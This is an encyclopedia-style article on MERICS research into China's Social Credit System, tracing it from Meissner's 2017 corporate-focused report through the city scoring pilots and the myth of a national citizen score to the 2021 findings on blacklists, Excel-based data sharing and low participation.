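# MERICS research on China's Social Credit System and data-driven governance

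## The plan for the Social Credit System and Meissner's 2017 report

The Social Credit System is a set of Chinese government policies for recording whether companies, people and public bodies obey laws and court orders, and for rewarding or punishing them accordingly. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, has studied the system since the mid-2010s. MERICS's May 2017 report dealt mainly with the regulation of companies, although the system became famous abroad as a supposed scheme to give every citizen a score.

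MERICS is a non-profit institute whose sole shareholder is the Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. In 2024, MERICS had a budget of just under 4 million euros, and the foundation supplied 52.6 percent of its funding, according to MERICS's *Governance*. German ministries, the European Commission and British government departments also help fund its research, and companies can buy membership. The institute advises the German parliament and government. Beijing sanctioned it some years after the 2017 report, as Lo reported in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*.

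The system grew out of work on credit checks. A group at the Institute of World Economics and Politics in Beijing developed the basic concepts in the late 1990s, according to *Chinas gesellschaftliches Bonitätssystem* (Meissner 2017), the German edition of the May report. Mirjam Meissner headed MERICS's programme on economy and technology when the report appeared. Lin Junyue, a member of the Beijing group, had trained and worked in the United States as a specialist in credit checks, and he and his colleagues argued that China should develop its own approach. Local pilots began in the early 2000s. The China Quarterly article *China's Corporate Social Credit System* explains that China lacked a working legal system for its new markets and that planners wanted a self-enforcing mechanism.

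In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, made the idea national policy in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), which covers government affairs, commerce, society at large and the courts. The outline attributes the persistence of food and drug scandals, counterfeiting, tax evasion and academic misconduct, despite repeated bans, to weak rewards for honesty and light penalties for breaking trust. It calls for basic laws and standards, credit records for the whole of society and a working scheme of rewards and punishments to be in place by 2020. It also presents the system as a way to reduce government interference in the economy, a point on which Meissner later built much of her argument.

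Ministries then began to build the system, led by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the planning agency, and the central bank. Every person and organisation was to have an identification number so that agencies could match their records, China Daily (2014) reported when the Planning Outline came out. Since October 2015 government bodies have exchanged records through a central database, the National Credit Information Sharing Platform. The public can look up records and blacklists on a website, Credit China. Published blacklists name serious offenders, while red lists name those whose conduct the authorities commend. Under "joint punishment", many agencies impose sanctions on an offender whom only one agency or court has listed. From August 2015 the NDRC and the central bank selected 43 cities and districts as pilots, and some cities went on to test points systems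 for residents.

### The argument of 2016

Before MERICS published a full report on the system, Meissner and Jost Wübbeke set out a theory of it in "IT-Backed Authoritarianism", a chapter of Heilmann and Stepan's *China's Core Executive* (2016). The chapter draws on more than forty government documents from 2014 and 2015. Meissner and Wübbeke argue that human decisions are the main source of uncertainty for a government that wants its rules obeyed, because officials, judges and police officers have biases, decide case by case and sometimes take bribes. Software that evaluates conduct around the clock, by criteria the Communist Party has chosen, would leave less to their discretion.

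Provinces and companies would send their data to central databases and get some of it back. Only the central state would hold the complete set, which would strengthen it against local governments as well as citizens. Meissner and Wübbeke doubted whether China had the technical capacity, and they expected provinces and ministries to treat the merging of data as a question of power. Even so, they thought effective implementation was realistic, barring an economic crisis or another severe shock.

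The chapter treats individuals and companies alike. In its examples, a professional driver's speeding might damage the employer's credit score, and a man might end a friendship with a neighbour whose low score was pulling down his own. A graphic shows data on age, driving habits, circles of friends, research spending and much else combined into one "Social Credit Score". A year later, Meissner's report left out the friends and neighbours and, at least in its text, the single score.

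### From data to self-restraint

MERICS published Meissner's *China's Social Credit System* on 24 May 2017, according to ChinaFile's listing, and the German edition on 3 August. Meissner had analysed more than 100 government documents from 2011 onwards. She started from the view that the system's main purpose was to steer companies, and that foreign observers were wrong to focus on individuals. An ordinary credit agency checks whether borrowers repay their debts. Under this system, a company would also lose standing for missing emissions targets, breaking workplace safety rules or delivering online orders late.

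Central, provincial and city governments supply data to a centrally controlled platform, and the plan was for industry associations and commercial rating agencies to do the same. Meissner found that in 2017 the National Credit Information Sharing Platform took in 400 datasets from about 30 ministries and agencies. About 80 percent of the data concerned companies. About 75 percent of the government data on the platform was open to the public, and agencies kept the rest for restricted exchange or for use among themselves. The records covered registered capital, legal representatives, annual reports, criminal records, product safety, environmental protection, workplace safety, tax fraud and intellectual property violations. Meissner took the count of datasets from a catalogue that the NDRC issued in July 2016, which is good evidence of what agencies had to share but weaker evidence of how complete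 or accurate their entries were.

Real-time data were to come later. Online marketplaces could report on payment, delivery and customer satisfaction. Sensors in factory chimneys could measure emissions, smart meters could measure energy use, and on-board units in cars could transmit data on the driver's behaviour and the vehicle's technical performance. MERICS's English summary, *China's Social Credit System*, described the potential for such monitoring as "almost unlimited".

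Many organisations carried out evaluations. Credit China and a second government website published good and bad records. The central bank's credit reference centre assessed companies, and agencies already consulted its assessments when they awarded contracts. Industry associations and ministries were drawing up separate ratings for cars, energy, finance and online trade. As of March 2017 there were also 137 commercial rating companies, and Alibaba, Baidu and the property group Wanda were among the firms entering the market. Alibaba's financial affiliate ran Sesame Credit, a voluntary consumer score that many foreigners mistook for the state system. The government intended to give the commercial raters official data in exchange for their own. Meissner wrote that it was still unclear whether much data actually moved between them and the platform.

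Under the plans that Meissner read, a company with a bad rating could face more expensive loans, higher taxes than compliant competitors, a ban on issuing bonds and worse chances of winning publicly funded projects. It might also need official approval to invest in industries where others invest freely. In serious cases, online marketplaces could close its account. Its managers' personal ratings could also fall, and they might then be unable to buy tickets for high-speed trains or international business flights. A fully compliant company could expect low taxes, good credit terms, generous state support and a largely open market.

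Companies would anticipate all this and adjust beforehand. Chinese officials call this the "self-restraint of companies" (企业自我约束), and it is central to Meissner's argument. If firms police themselves to protect their ratings, the state need only set rules, standards and algorithms, and can keep visible intervention in the market to a minimum. The Planning Outline's promise of less interference is therefore compatible with the leadership's wish for more control. Meissner applied the same reasoning to market access. China was replacing its catalogues of permitted investments with shorter lists of restricted ones, and the Social Credit System would offset this opening by limiting full access to companies with a clean record. Officials were to test the link between records and access in places including new free trade zones in Sichuan and Shaanxi.

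Her example of the electric-car quota shows how the parts work together. In 2016 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology circulated draft rules on fuel consumption and "new energy" vehicles. Meissner read them to mean that a manufacturer that missed its quota would get bad social credit ratings. If a carmaker missed it, the shortfall would enter its record, and agencies and lenders would see the lower rating. Its bank would charge more interest, and it would be at a disadvantage when bidding for city contracts. At some point building the electric cars would become cheaper than not building them, and the board would invest, without an order from any official, in a technology it would have left to others on business grounds alone.

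The quota is industrial policy, which goes well beyond making companies obey the law. Meissner's boldest claim was that ratings would make firms follow the government's technological aims as closely as its safety rules. The only concrete rule she cites for this claim is that draft.

### What existed in 2017 and what Meissner expected

Much of the above describes plans or possibilities, and the system Meissner describes as existing in 2017 was far more modest. The two government websites were simple directories of positive and negative information, much less sophisticated than modern credit rating. The blacklists named thousands of companies that could not issue bonds or buy into listed firms, and the State Council had told agencies to consult such lists when granting approvals or awarding contracts. Judging by the catalogue, much of the data probably still existed on paper and came from in-person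 inspections. Outsiders did not know the algorithms or criteria behind the various ratings.

There was also no single score. Several systems existed side by side, with different criteria and purposes, and the plans provided for a decentralised market in ratings. Meissner thought the government would probably not calculate one uniform rating per company, though she did not rule out centralisation once the technology was good enough. Unfortunately, the graphic near the front of the report obscures this. It lists the data collected and the effects on companies and their managers, and links them with the label "social credit points", so a reader who looked only at the graphic would have pictured something close to the score of 2016.

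Meissner wrote that if the pilots with real-time monitoring succeeded, a lower rating and the penalties attached to it could follow within seconds of an offence. For example, if a factory's energy use jumped above the permitted level, the meter would report the excess, the software would lower the factory's rating, and the sanction would take effect before any inspector had heard of it. The basic structures were to be in place by 2020, and the full effects were not expected before then. She ranked the system among the fastest-moving of the Chinese leadership's top-priority projects.

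She also listed reasons why the plan might go wrong. Alibaba, Baidu and the online retailer JD might refuse to share their data, which were their most valuable product. Provinces and cities might withhold theirs too. Real-time systems would have to process enormous quantities of data and were open to fraud. She cited a case from that spring in which companies had falsified real-time emissions readings. The same could happen in the factory example, because the automatic sanction depends on a sensor that the factory's owner has an incentive to tamper with.

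Meissner's report draws on more than 100 official documents, which are strong evidence of what Beijing wanted but weak evidence of what a tax office in Chengdu would do with a company's record. Meissner recognized this limit, and the body of the report is full of "could" and "if". Her opening summary is firmer, saying that automatically assigned and constantly updated ratings "will" directly affect a company's business prospects. MERICS's later *China's Social Credit System in 2021* found that the system still relied heavily on human investigations and decisions. This counts against the forecast of automation, though the report's description of lists and paper files has held up.

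### What foreign companies stood to gain or lose

The official documents did not distinguish between Chinese and foreign companies, or between private and state-owned ones. Meissner concluded that the system would very probably apply fully to foreign firms, and she saw some advantage for them. European companies had long complained that Chinese competitors got away with breaches for which European firms would be punished. Applying the same rating mechanisms to everyone could create what the English summary calls a "more level playing field". Public records would also help firms check prospective partners and takeover targets.

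She accepted this only in part, because equal rules on paper did not guarantee equal treatment when a ministry awarded a contract. Ratings could themselves become a new and very subtle form of discrimination if officials used them to favour Chinese companies systematically. Because the algorithms were secret, a foreign firm with a poor rating would find it hard to show that anything improper had happened. The two predictions can be partly reconciled, since both depend on how much discretion officials keep. A fully automatic system would leave little room for favouritism in individual cases, though bias could still enter through the criteria. The system Meissner observed was far from automatic.

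Full compliance would protect a foreign company from severe punishment, but the company would be as exposed as its Chinese rivals to industrial policy and might have to make investments that made no business sense. Its data would also be at risk from thieves and from the authorities. For example, an on-board unit that collects data on a car's driver can also transmit engineering data that a German carmaker would want to keep secret. Meissner also expected many errors in the early years, with law-abiding companies receiving bad ratings and offenders good ones.

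Meissner advised companies to study the plans for their own industries, and urged business associations and diplomats to try to influence the rules while Beijing was still writing them.

### Reception among European businesses

The press reported the firmer version. When the report was released, Zheng wrote in the South China Morning Post article *New credit-rating system gives China big carrot but even bigger stick* that companies would have to contend with automatically generated ratings, and that the full effects could be felt by 2020. Zheng added that how the final rating was produced remained opaque.

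On 11 July 2017 Björn Conrad, then MERICS's vice president for research, presented the findings to the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China. *The Impact of Big Data* (2017), the Chamber's account of the event, describes the system's basic principle as using big data "to automatically generate scores for individuals and companies". A compliant company that invested in a favoured technology would have "a high social credit score". The account again merges the many separate ratings into one score, and it describes a plan almost as if it were already in operation. The Chamber's view of the benefits and dangers was close to Meissner's. It hoped for a more level playing field and better compliance, and it worried about pressure on foreign firms and about opaque algorithms. The Chamber itself added that nobody yet knew whether a company could appeal.

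Two years later the Chamber published a much longer study, *The Digital Hand*, with the consultancy Sinolytics. In the foreword, Jörg Wuttke, the Chamber's president, warned that the corporate system "could mean life or death for individual companies" and thanked Björn Conrad and Mirjam Meissner, who wrote the study. Both had left MERICS. Conrad had co-founded Sinolytics in 2018 and Meissner had joined it as a senior analyst, according to their profiles at the Global Public Policy Institute, another Berlin think tank. Wuttke now sits on MERICS's advisory board. Because of these links, the study cannot count as independent confirmation of the 2017 analysis, which it develops. Sinolytics also sells advice on China, so it stood to gain if companies felt unprepared.

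European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (2019) was nonetheless better documented. Conrad and Meissner drew on nearly 1,500 government documents and estimated that a large multinational faced about 30 ratings and compliance records, based on some 300 requirements. Tax, customs and environmental authorities each graded companies with points or letters. Other agencies only recorded breaches, and enough of these could put a firm on a blacklist. Most of the requirements restated existing law, and most were precise. The difficulty for companies was finding them, because they were scattered across hundreds of documents.

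In the study's foreword, Wuttke describes a system that uses real-time monitoring and big data to detect conduct immediately and raise or lower a company's score. But a few pages later, Conrad and Meissner describe the system as "still far from being fully implemented", with incomplete sanctions, poor data-sharing and big data technology well short of its potential. They expected closing these gaps to take until after 2020. The foreword's account spread more widely. The Globe Post's *Foreign Firms Unprepared for China's 'Life-or-Death' Rating System* (2019), a report from the news agency AFP, led with sanctions and constant surveillance and stated that all businesses would have to install cameras and pass the data to the government. The study's summary mentions video surveillance only as one of several sources of data for a new government database.

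The two authors had changed their view of the single score since 2017. They saw State Council guidance of July 2019 as a clearer sign that the government was preparing a comprehensive "meta-score" on top of the separate ratings, although it remained unclear how the ratings would be combined and what the score would be for. Conrad told AFP only that Beijing planned to bring all the ratings into one database by the end of the year, but the next sentence of the article called this "a single score".

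## City pilots and the belief in a single citizen score, 2017 to 2022

Foreign accounts of how China treats its citizens went much further than the "single score" that AFP reported for companies. In the popular version, one algorithm uses data from surveillance cameras and the internet all over China to give every citizen a score that determines their place in society. In *China's social credit score* (2022), the MERICS analyst Vincent Brussee collected such claims from European parliamentary debates and online commentary. One was "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education," although 950 is the highest possible score on Alibaba's Sesame Credit.

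### How a few schemes came to stand for the whole

An early and prominent example is The Economist's *Big data, meet Big Brother*, published on 17 December 2016 under the line "China invents the digital totalitarian state". The Economist looked for clues to what a national system might mean in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province. From 2010 the county government gave residents points for good behaviour, such as winning a national honour, and took points away for minor traffic offences and for "illegally petitioning higher authorities for help". High scorers could get faster promotion at work or jump the queue for public housing. The Economist also reported that the project had failed, with patchy data and a public backlash, so Suining gave the headline little support. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, ranks The Economist as the most hyperbolic of the Western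 outlets, citing this headline and another from 2016, "China's Digital Dictatorship".

Other writers described the score as if it already existed or soon would. Leng's South China Morning Post article, *In China, big data is watching you*, said that the government's platform "generates ratings for each Chinese citizen, business and authority". The Strategist's *China's big-data big brother* was more cautious, suggesting that Beijing could eventually combine credit ratings, online behaviour, health records and expressions of party loyalty in one score. In *Big data and the social credit system*, the Government of Canada warned that the system would make it possible to measure "individual loyalty to the state".

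Sesame Credit resembled the popular idea of a single citizen score more closely than any government program did. According to *Central Planning, Local Experiments*, a MERICS study of the pilots (Ohlberg, Ahmed and Lang 2017), users who joined got a score between 350 and 950, based on their online purchases, demographic details, punctuality in paying bills and social connections. Ant Financial, the Alibaba affiliate that ran it, did not disclose exactly how it calculated the score. Users could earn rewards such as renting umbrellas, electric bikes and even cars without a deposit.

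According to Schweizer Monat's *How Orwellian Is Chinas Social Credit System?*, Sesame Credit was far more sophisticated than the government's schemes, none of which used private companies' data or AI-based ratings. Media reports confused the two, so Alibaba's product came to look like a trial run for the state's plan. Lucy Peng, Ant Financial's chief executive, probably added to the confusion when she said that Sesame Credit would ensure that "the bad people in society don't have a place to go", a remark that *The Global Age of Algorithm* quotes from Wired.

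In 2015 the central bank allowed eight companies, including Ant Financial, to try out credit scoring, but by July 2017 it had decided not to license any of them. Ohlberg and colleagues reported that the bank objected because the companies had protected users' privacy poorly, had collected data irrelevant to creditworthiness, and had conflicts of interest because they competed with one another in online trade and finance. The bank instead set up a joint company, Baihang Credit, in which all eight took part. According to Schweizer Monat, Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly reluctant to give Baihang their data, much as Meissner had feared in 2017.

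### What the government and the cities were doing in 2017

Ohlberg worked at MERICS. Ahmed was a doctoral student at Berkeley and Lang a research associate in Frankfurt, according to ChinaFile. They wanted to know how far the government had got with the project and how Chinese media described it. They used Meltwater software to gather 48,152 articles from more than 3,000 mainland news sources, along with 1,723 social media posts, all from January to June 2017. They also chose the 200 most relevant news sources by hand, which gave them a smaller set of 9,481 articles.

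These articles presented the Social Credit System as a cure for almost every problem, from tainted food to corruption. Journalists wrote far more about moral integrity than about borrowing. In the smaller set, the Chinese word for integrity (诚信) appeared about 6,400 times and the word for financial credit information (征信) about 2,600 times. Neither party-state nor private media questioned the need for the system, and critics mostly criticized the commercial raters. Some banking officials, for example, complained that mixing economic and non-economic criteria, as Sesame Credit did, was no help in judging credit risk.

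On social media, too, people mainly discussed how to raise their Sesame Credit scores. Ohlberg and colleagues cite an article about hackers who charged a fee to add several houses, an expensive car or an elite degree to a user's profile, though this raised the score by only a few points. Both in China and abroad, the commercial score was evidently better known than the state's schemes. Beyond that, the posts are weak evidence of what citizens thought, because many were copies of news articles and Ohlberg and colleagues could not rule out censorship or self-censorship as a reason there were so few.

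At the national level, they found measures that were "still relatively basic". Ministries were signing data-sharing agreements, and the common identification numbers planned in 2014 were gradually replacing the agencies' own. The main activity was publishing blacklists. Companies were listed for breaking laws in a number of areas, and individuals mostly for resisting court orders. Judgment defaulters, people who can pay what a court has ordered but do not, could lose the right to fly, take high-speed trains or send their children to private schools. These penalties followed from a court's listing and did not depend on a score.

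Only some of the pilots scored residents. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave each resident a score of up to 1,000 points. Residents lost points for littering, jaywalking or running a traffic light, and earned good ratings for exemplary conduct such as caring for aged parents. The city converted the score into a grade from AAA to D. Government offices gave preferential treatment to residents with good grades and set additional requirements for those with bad ones. Ohlberg and colleagues cite a June 2017 newspaper report by Kai Strittmatter for the points and grades. They give no figures on how many residents had dropped a grade or how this had affected them, so the study is better evidence of Rongcheng's rules than of their effects.

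Shanghai's scheme was milder. In November 2016 the city government launched the Honest Shanghai app, which used facial recognition and drew on data from more than 100 government sources. Users entered an ID number and within 24 hours received one of three ratings: "very good", "good" or "bad". Taking part was voluntary, and good ratings earned rewards but bad ones carried no penalty. Ohlberg and colleagues pointed out that this could change if the city made the app compulsory.

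Some of the harshest experiments involved no scoring. In Sanmen and Dengfeng counties, courts gave telephone companies lists of judgment defaulters, some of whom owed only a few thousand yuan. Anyone who called a listed defaulter first heard a message saying that the court had blacklisted the defaulter and asking the caller to urge them to comply.

### Alarm at MERICS

Ohlberg and colleagues still expected the system to "fundamentally reshape" China. They argued that even if the pilots were only partly adopted nationwide, with working data-sharing, the government would gain "massive powers over all natural and legal persons". They also saw Sesame Credit's use of online behaviour and social networks as a possible tool for totalitarian surveillance.

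The study's best-known sentence describes the system, "as currently envisioned", as a project that "touches on almost all aspects of everyday life". The quotation printed in the margin of the same page and ChinaFile's notice of the study both leave out "as currently envisioned". Without those words, a sentence about a plan reads as a description of China in 2017. The map at the front of the study also blurs the text's distinction between commercial and government schemes. Its list of measures in force nationwide or in several provinces puts deposit-free flats for Sesame Credit users next to court blacklists and tax ratings.

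Sebastian Heilmann used stronger language. He led MERICS from its founding in 2013 until 2018, according to Swiss Re's *Sebastian Heilmann*. He coined the term "digital Leninism" for the combination of a disciplined, obedient party with digital surveillance and big data. The term appears in his post *Big Data reshapes China's approach to governance*, which Fiskesjö (2017), in *Digital authoritarianism/Leninism*, dates to 2 October 2017 on the MERICS blog. The post's opening summary, which survives in a copy on the blog Mike Norman Economics, calls China's "determined pursuit" of digital Leninism a major challenge to liberal market economies and democracies.

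A month earlier, on 31 August, MERICS (2017) had used the German form, "Digitaler Leninismus", more cautiously. The paper argued that if Xi Jinping's disciplined, IT-backed rule proved effective and economically productive, this would show how control technologies based on big data can support an authoritarian government.

Heilmann applied the idea to social credit. In a talk summary quoted in ChinaSource's *Digital Leninism*, he wrote that regulators aimed to compile scores "for every market participant" and so obtain regularly updated profiles of all companies and citizens. He told Leng that the system went beyond what Orwell had imagined because it was "a daily update, something that constantly moves with you".

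Ohlberg and colleagues also wrote that digital sensors could collect and assess data on behaviour in real time, and that their growing use was one way the system went beyond foreign credit scoring. But the national measures they found in operation fell far short of daily updates, and ministries were still struggling to share their data. Heilmann's idea of "digital Leninism" does not depend entirely on citizen scores, since it also covers economic planning and wider social control, but his remarks on social credit treated an aim as though it were nearly achieved. Because he was the head of MERICS, journalists could cite him as an expert who supported the popular account.

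### What students thought of a citizen score

Western commentators often assumed that Chinese people cared little about surveillance, and a survey by Genia Kostka of the Freie Universität Berlin, which found 80 percent approval of the social credit system, seemed to support them. In *What Do Young Chinese Think about Social Credit?*, Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020) wanted to see whether people would still approve when they judged specific measures. Between December 2018 and April 2019 they ran an anonymous online survey of students at three mainland universities and put the same questions to students in Taiwan and Germany. They report 553 respondents in total, but their three groups (215 from mainland China, 227 from Germany and 61 from Taiwan) add up to 503.

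The students rated four proposals. Under the first, anyone phoning a judgment defaulter would hear a message like the ones in Sanmen and Dengfeng. The second would use cameras and facial recognition to fine traffic offenders immediately. The third would extend this to all kinds of behaviour, from paying promptly to sorting rubbish, and combine the results in one score that decided, for instance, whether a person could book a high-speed train ticket. The fourth would use a behavioural score to decide who could get a loan.

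Between 41 and 57 percent of the mainland students viewed each proposal positively or very positively. They liked the automatic traffic fines best and the telephone message least, with 31 percent against it. No proposal got more than 19 percent approval in Germany, and approval among the Taiwanese students was between the two. When asked about risks, the mainland students worried most about government surveillance and about institutions putting their own interests first. They were much less concerned about private companies receiving their data, even though China's official media had written mainly about abuses by companies.

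Rieger and colleagues then told the students about possible benefits and dangers and asked them to rate the single score again. Approval fell from 53 to 29 percent among mainland students, did not change in Taiwan, and rose slightly in Germany.

Rieger and colleagues think that censorship and selective reporting are the most likely explanation for this fall, because mainland students had heard little about the risks. Ignorance alone cannot fully explain it. Thirty percent of the mainland students had never come across such measures in the media, but neither had 29 percent of the Taiwanese, who have a free press and did not change their minds. One-sided coverage is a better explanation, since mainland students who had seen reports remembered them as more favourable than the Taiwanese and German students did. The sample is small and consists only of students, as Rieger and colleagues acknowledge,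 but a fall of 24 points after a short and deliberately neutral text suggests that the initial approval was weakly held.

The third proposal closely resembles the popular account. Rieger and colleagues wrote that their examples came from real pilots, and stressed that China had no single, centrally coordinated system. But none of the pilots in the December 2017 study combined facial recognition, a score for all behaviour and a ban on train travel. The bans came from court blacklists. The 53 percent therefore measures support for a largely hypothetical scheme, not for what Chinese courts and cities were doing.

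### Why no national score followed

Brussee's commentary appeared on 11 February 2022, according to *Digital China*, a list of MERICS publications. He argued that a national citizen score "simply does not exist" and that Beijing was unlikely to create one, because it had seen something similar tried and disliked the result.

He wrote that the main blueprints for the system contained no reference to large-scale scoring of individuals. The idea entered national policy only in late 2016, when the State Council said it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". The phrase probably comes from the guidance on personal creditworthiness that its General Office put online on 30 December, two weeks after The Economist's article. People who feared a national points scheme in 2017 were wrong to think one already existed, but they had not invented the idea.

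By then several cities had their own schemes or plans. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions and online comments. Suzhou planned penalties for people who missed reservations or cheated in online games. Official media later criticised many such pilots, and others never got beyond the planning stage. Critics in China most often objected that the scores unlawfully restricted citizens' legal rights or tracked behaviour unrelated to "credit".

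In 2019 the central authorities formally stated that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens, and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. Wenzhou had made ambitious plans in 2014, but the scheme it released in 2019 offered only encouragement. Rongcheng revised its rules in 2021 so that residents had to apply to take part and could only gain rewards. In December 2021 the central authorities narrowed the types of behaviour that the system could cover. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and says that few people use them.

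Brussee gives two further reasons to doubt that a national score is coming. Most people are "well-behaved" by the government's standards, and it already has covert tools for suppressing the dissidents it worries about, so scoring everyone would waste effort. A score covering all of a person's conduct would also be too opaque to be useful. His example is Alibaba, which had the highest possible company score in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour and the official crackdown on technology firms.

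The history is stronger evidence than the efficiency argument, because governments sometimes build inefficient systems. Beijing restricted local scores when it could have expanded them. This does not rule out a later change of mind, because the State Council had itself raised the idea of personal scores in 2016.

China had no national citizen score, and no algorithm combined camera footage and internet activity to produce one, so the popular account was false on its central points. The state system ran mostly on government records. Cameras did play a part in some places. Schweizer Monat reports that in Shenzhen, people identified by facial recognition as having jaywalked five times could be put on a blacklist. The police would have had the cameras without social credit, which added a further penalty.

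Some details in foreign reports were true of particular places for a time. Residents of Suining County could lose points for petitioning the authorities, and residents of the city of Rongcheng with a low grade could face extra bureaucratic hurdles. But the reporters wrongly treated Suining's failed experiment, or Rongcheng's rules, as a preview of the whole country.

Several serious harms do not depend on a score. Officials published blacklisted people's names, photographs and ID numbers, and in some cases their home addresses. A company's offence could keep its legal representative's children out of private school. In 2017 Ohlberg and colleagues found no uniform rules for credit repair, the procedure for removing a negative record after the offender has put the offence right. They added that policymakers had not dealt with the lasting damage of public shaming, even for minor offences.

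Brussee's larger complaint was that talk of a fictional score distracts from people who live under much more invasive surveillance. The clearest case is Xinjiang. According to *The Global Age of Algorithm*, the authorities there used algorithms to rate residents "safe" or "unsafe" based on data about their families, movements and purchases, and often detained those they considered a threat. This was a separate security programme, aimed mainly at the Uyghur minority, but it comes closer to the popular account than anything in the Social Credit System.

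## What MERICS found in the records, 2020 to 2022

The Planning Outline ran until the end of 2020, and foreign media coverage had suggested that a single national system would be working by then. MERICS analysts Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee examined what officials had actually built. MERICS published their study, *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, on 3 March 2021 and updated it on 9 May 2022. A grant from the British Foreign Office supported the research.

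The newest sources in the 2022 version date from February 2021, so it describes the system roughly as it stood at the end of 2020. Several of its main findings were certainly in the original March 2021 version, because they appear in DataEthics' summary of it, *China's Social Credit System anno 2021 is fragmented*. These are the number of people using city scores, the share of judgment defaulters on the blacklists, the reliance on Excel, the Covid-19 listings and the threats to parents in Inner Mongolia. The other figures, including the total number of listings, come from the 2022 text.

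Drinhausen and Brussee collected 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities issued between 2003 and 2020, and about 1,000 more from selected cities. They also compiled blacklists and red lists from the local Credit China websites of 28 model cities, which the central government chose in 2018 and 2019 as test beds for the whole country. The lists matter because rules alone are weak evidence of how officials apply them.

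They then counted which groups the national and provincial documents mentioned. Companies accounted for 73.3 percent of the mentions, government bodies for 13.3 percent, individuals for 10.3 percent and social organisations, such as charities, for most of the rest. Only Communist Party organisations were exempt from the system. Meissner had been right in 2017 that officials designed it mainly for companies.

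### From a company's file to joint punishment

The research firm Trivium China described the files in more detail in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, a November 2020 report for a US congressional commission. The report has the same title as the China Quarterly article. Agencies attach 19 kinds of record to each company's identification number. Seventeen existed before the Social Credit System, including registration details, annual reports, tax payments, inspection results and fines. The other two, blacklist and red list entries, were new.

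A typical record starts when a local inspector finds a breach at a company. The inspector's agency issues a penalty, an official enters it by hand, and the agency passes the entry to the National Credit Information Sharing Platform. Many entries, such as permits, have nothing to do with misconduct. Minor offences can add up to a major one, which can put the company on a blacklist.

Each blacklist belongs to one agency or court, which decides whom to list under criteria set in advance. The tax authority, for example, can list a company that owes more than 100,000 yuan. Trivium counted forty national blacklists and eight red lists in November 2019. Each list has a memorandum in which other agencies agree how they will treat anyone on it.

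The agriculture ministry's blacklist carries 25 sanctions. If the ministry blacklists a company for breaking agricultural regulations, the finance ministry restricts its access to government contracts, and the central bank and the securities regulator restrict its share and bond issues. The natural resources ministry limits its use of government land, and the science ministry suspends approval of its research projects.

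MERICS found that when a company is listed for "severe untrustworthiness", its legal representative and anyone directly responsible can also be punished. According to Trivium, some memoranda extend this to board members and whoever actually controls the firm. These people may face the same travel bans as judgment defaulters, and may also be unable to buy property or manage companies in sensitive industries such as finance and chemicals. The aim is to stop owners from closing one business and offending again through another, but the penalties can also affect managers who had no part in the offence, including foreign executives who have never worked in China.

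### How many were listed

Drinhausen and Brussee found just over 700,000 people and companies on blacklists in the 28 model cities, equal to about 0.5 percent of the cities' combined population. Because the count includes companies, the share of residents on a blacklist was lower.

Between 70 and 90 percent of the listings were for judgment defaulters, so by number of listings, the Social Credit System was mostly a way for courts to collect debts. The remaining 70,000 to 210,000 listings covered all other offences, from tainted food to unpaid wages, in cities with a combined population larger than Japan's.

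MERICS also estimated that between 2018 and 2020 the authorities blacklisted 1 to 2 percent of companies and 0.15 to 0.3 percent of citizens each year. That is between 2 and 4 million people a year and, if Trivium's figure of 38.5 million enterprises is the right base, between 385,000 and 770,000 companies. So most of those on the blacklists were probably people, even though most of the rules were about companies. Counting sole traders as companies would narrow the gap between the two totals.

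Even a small number of listings can change how everyone else behaves, and Drinhausen and Brussee saw deterrence as one of the system's main purposes. The lists are public, and state media report widely on the punishments. In a survey by a China Youth Daily research centre, 83.9 percent of respondents feared they could be blacklisted without knowing it. This is evidence of anxiety, but neither the survey nor the MERICS study measured whether people or companies obeyed the law more often as a result.

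The system also covered foreign companies registered in China, as Meissner had expected. In 2020 Trivium checked the files of 51 American multinationals and found 44 on the red list for taxpayers, including Google and FedEx, which had both been involved in political disputes with China. It also found 1,391 state-owned enterprises on the courts' blacklist. These figures are evidence against Meissner's worry that officials would use ratings to favour Chinese firms, at least up to mid-2020. They are not conclusive, because a clean tax record is only one part of a file and inspectors still had considerable discretion.

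### Spreadsheets and missing records

The documents in the MERICS database were mostly about basic tasks, such as building databases and getting agencies to share their data, although Chinese officials often spoke of big data and artificial intelligence when they promoted the system. In the model cities, Drinhausen and Brussee found officials working with Excel worksheets and the messaging app WeChat. Some cities used the official data portal, while others uploaded spreadsheets from time to time, occasionally as news items or images. Because the model cities were meant to be examples for the rest of the country, ordinary cities were probably no further along.

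The study's best-known figure on data-sharing is that only 10 to 25 percent of the records in some agencies' blacklist databases reached the central one. It comes from Trivium, which compared the records in ten agencies' own databases with those on Credit China. Credit China had 89 percent of the blacklist records from the customs and tax authorities, about 25 percent of those from the transport ministry, 20 percent of those from the industry ministry and none from the housing ministry. The range of 10 to 25 percent therefore describes some of the weaker agencies and is not an average.

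Gaps of this size weaken joint punishment, which only works if other agencies know about a listing. When three quarters of the transport ministry's listings are missing from the central records, a bank or ministry that relies on those records will treat many blacklisted hauliers as if they had done nothing wrong. The errors can also harm companies. Drinhausen and Brussee found a foreign firm whose serious offence appeared on one official platform but not on the other, so a firm that checked only one could miss an offence on its record. *China* (Wang 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions by government, described data-sharing between agencies as still far from complete.

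Trivium knew of no case in which sensor data had led to a penalty without a human decision, although Meissner had expected penalties to follow automatically. Some of the sensors were in place by 2020, including in an industrial zone in Changshu, Jiangsu province, which monitored its factories' emissions, sewage and power use in real time. Officials there carried out an inspection whenever a reading was abnormal. A penalty still required an inspector to find a breach and impose a fine, and only the fine entered the company's file. The central database had no channel for receiving data directly from sensors or cameras.

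The city scores for residents were no more advanced. They relied mainly on digitised government paperwork, and Weihai decided to leave out data on jaywalking, running red lights and parking fees. Few people took part. MERICS reported that 1,872,316 people had activated an account in Hangzhou (about 15 percent of residents), 210,059 in Xiamen (about 5 percent) and 60,000 in Wuhu (about 1.5 percent). Even fewer used their accounts regularly. DataEthics cites the Dutch journalist Eefje Rammeloo, who reported 1.63 million participants among Suzhou's 13 million inhabitants, close to the share in Hangzhou.

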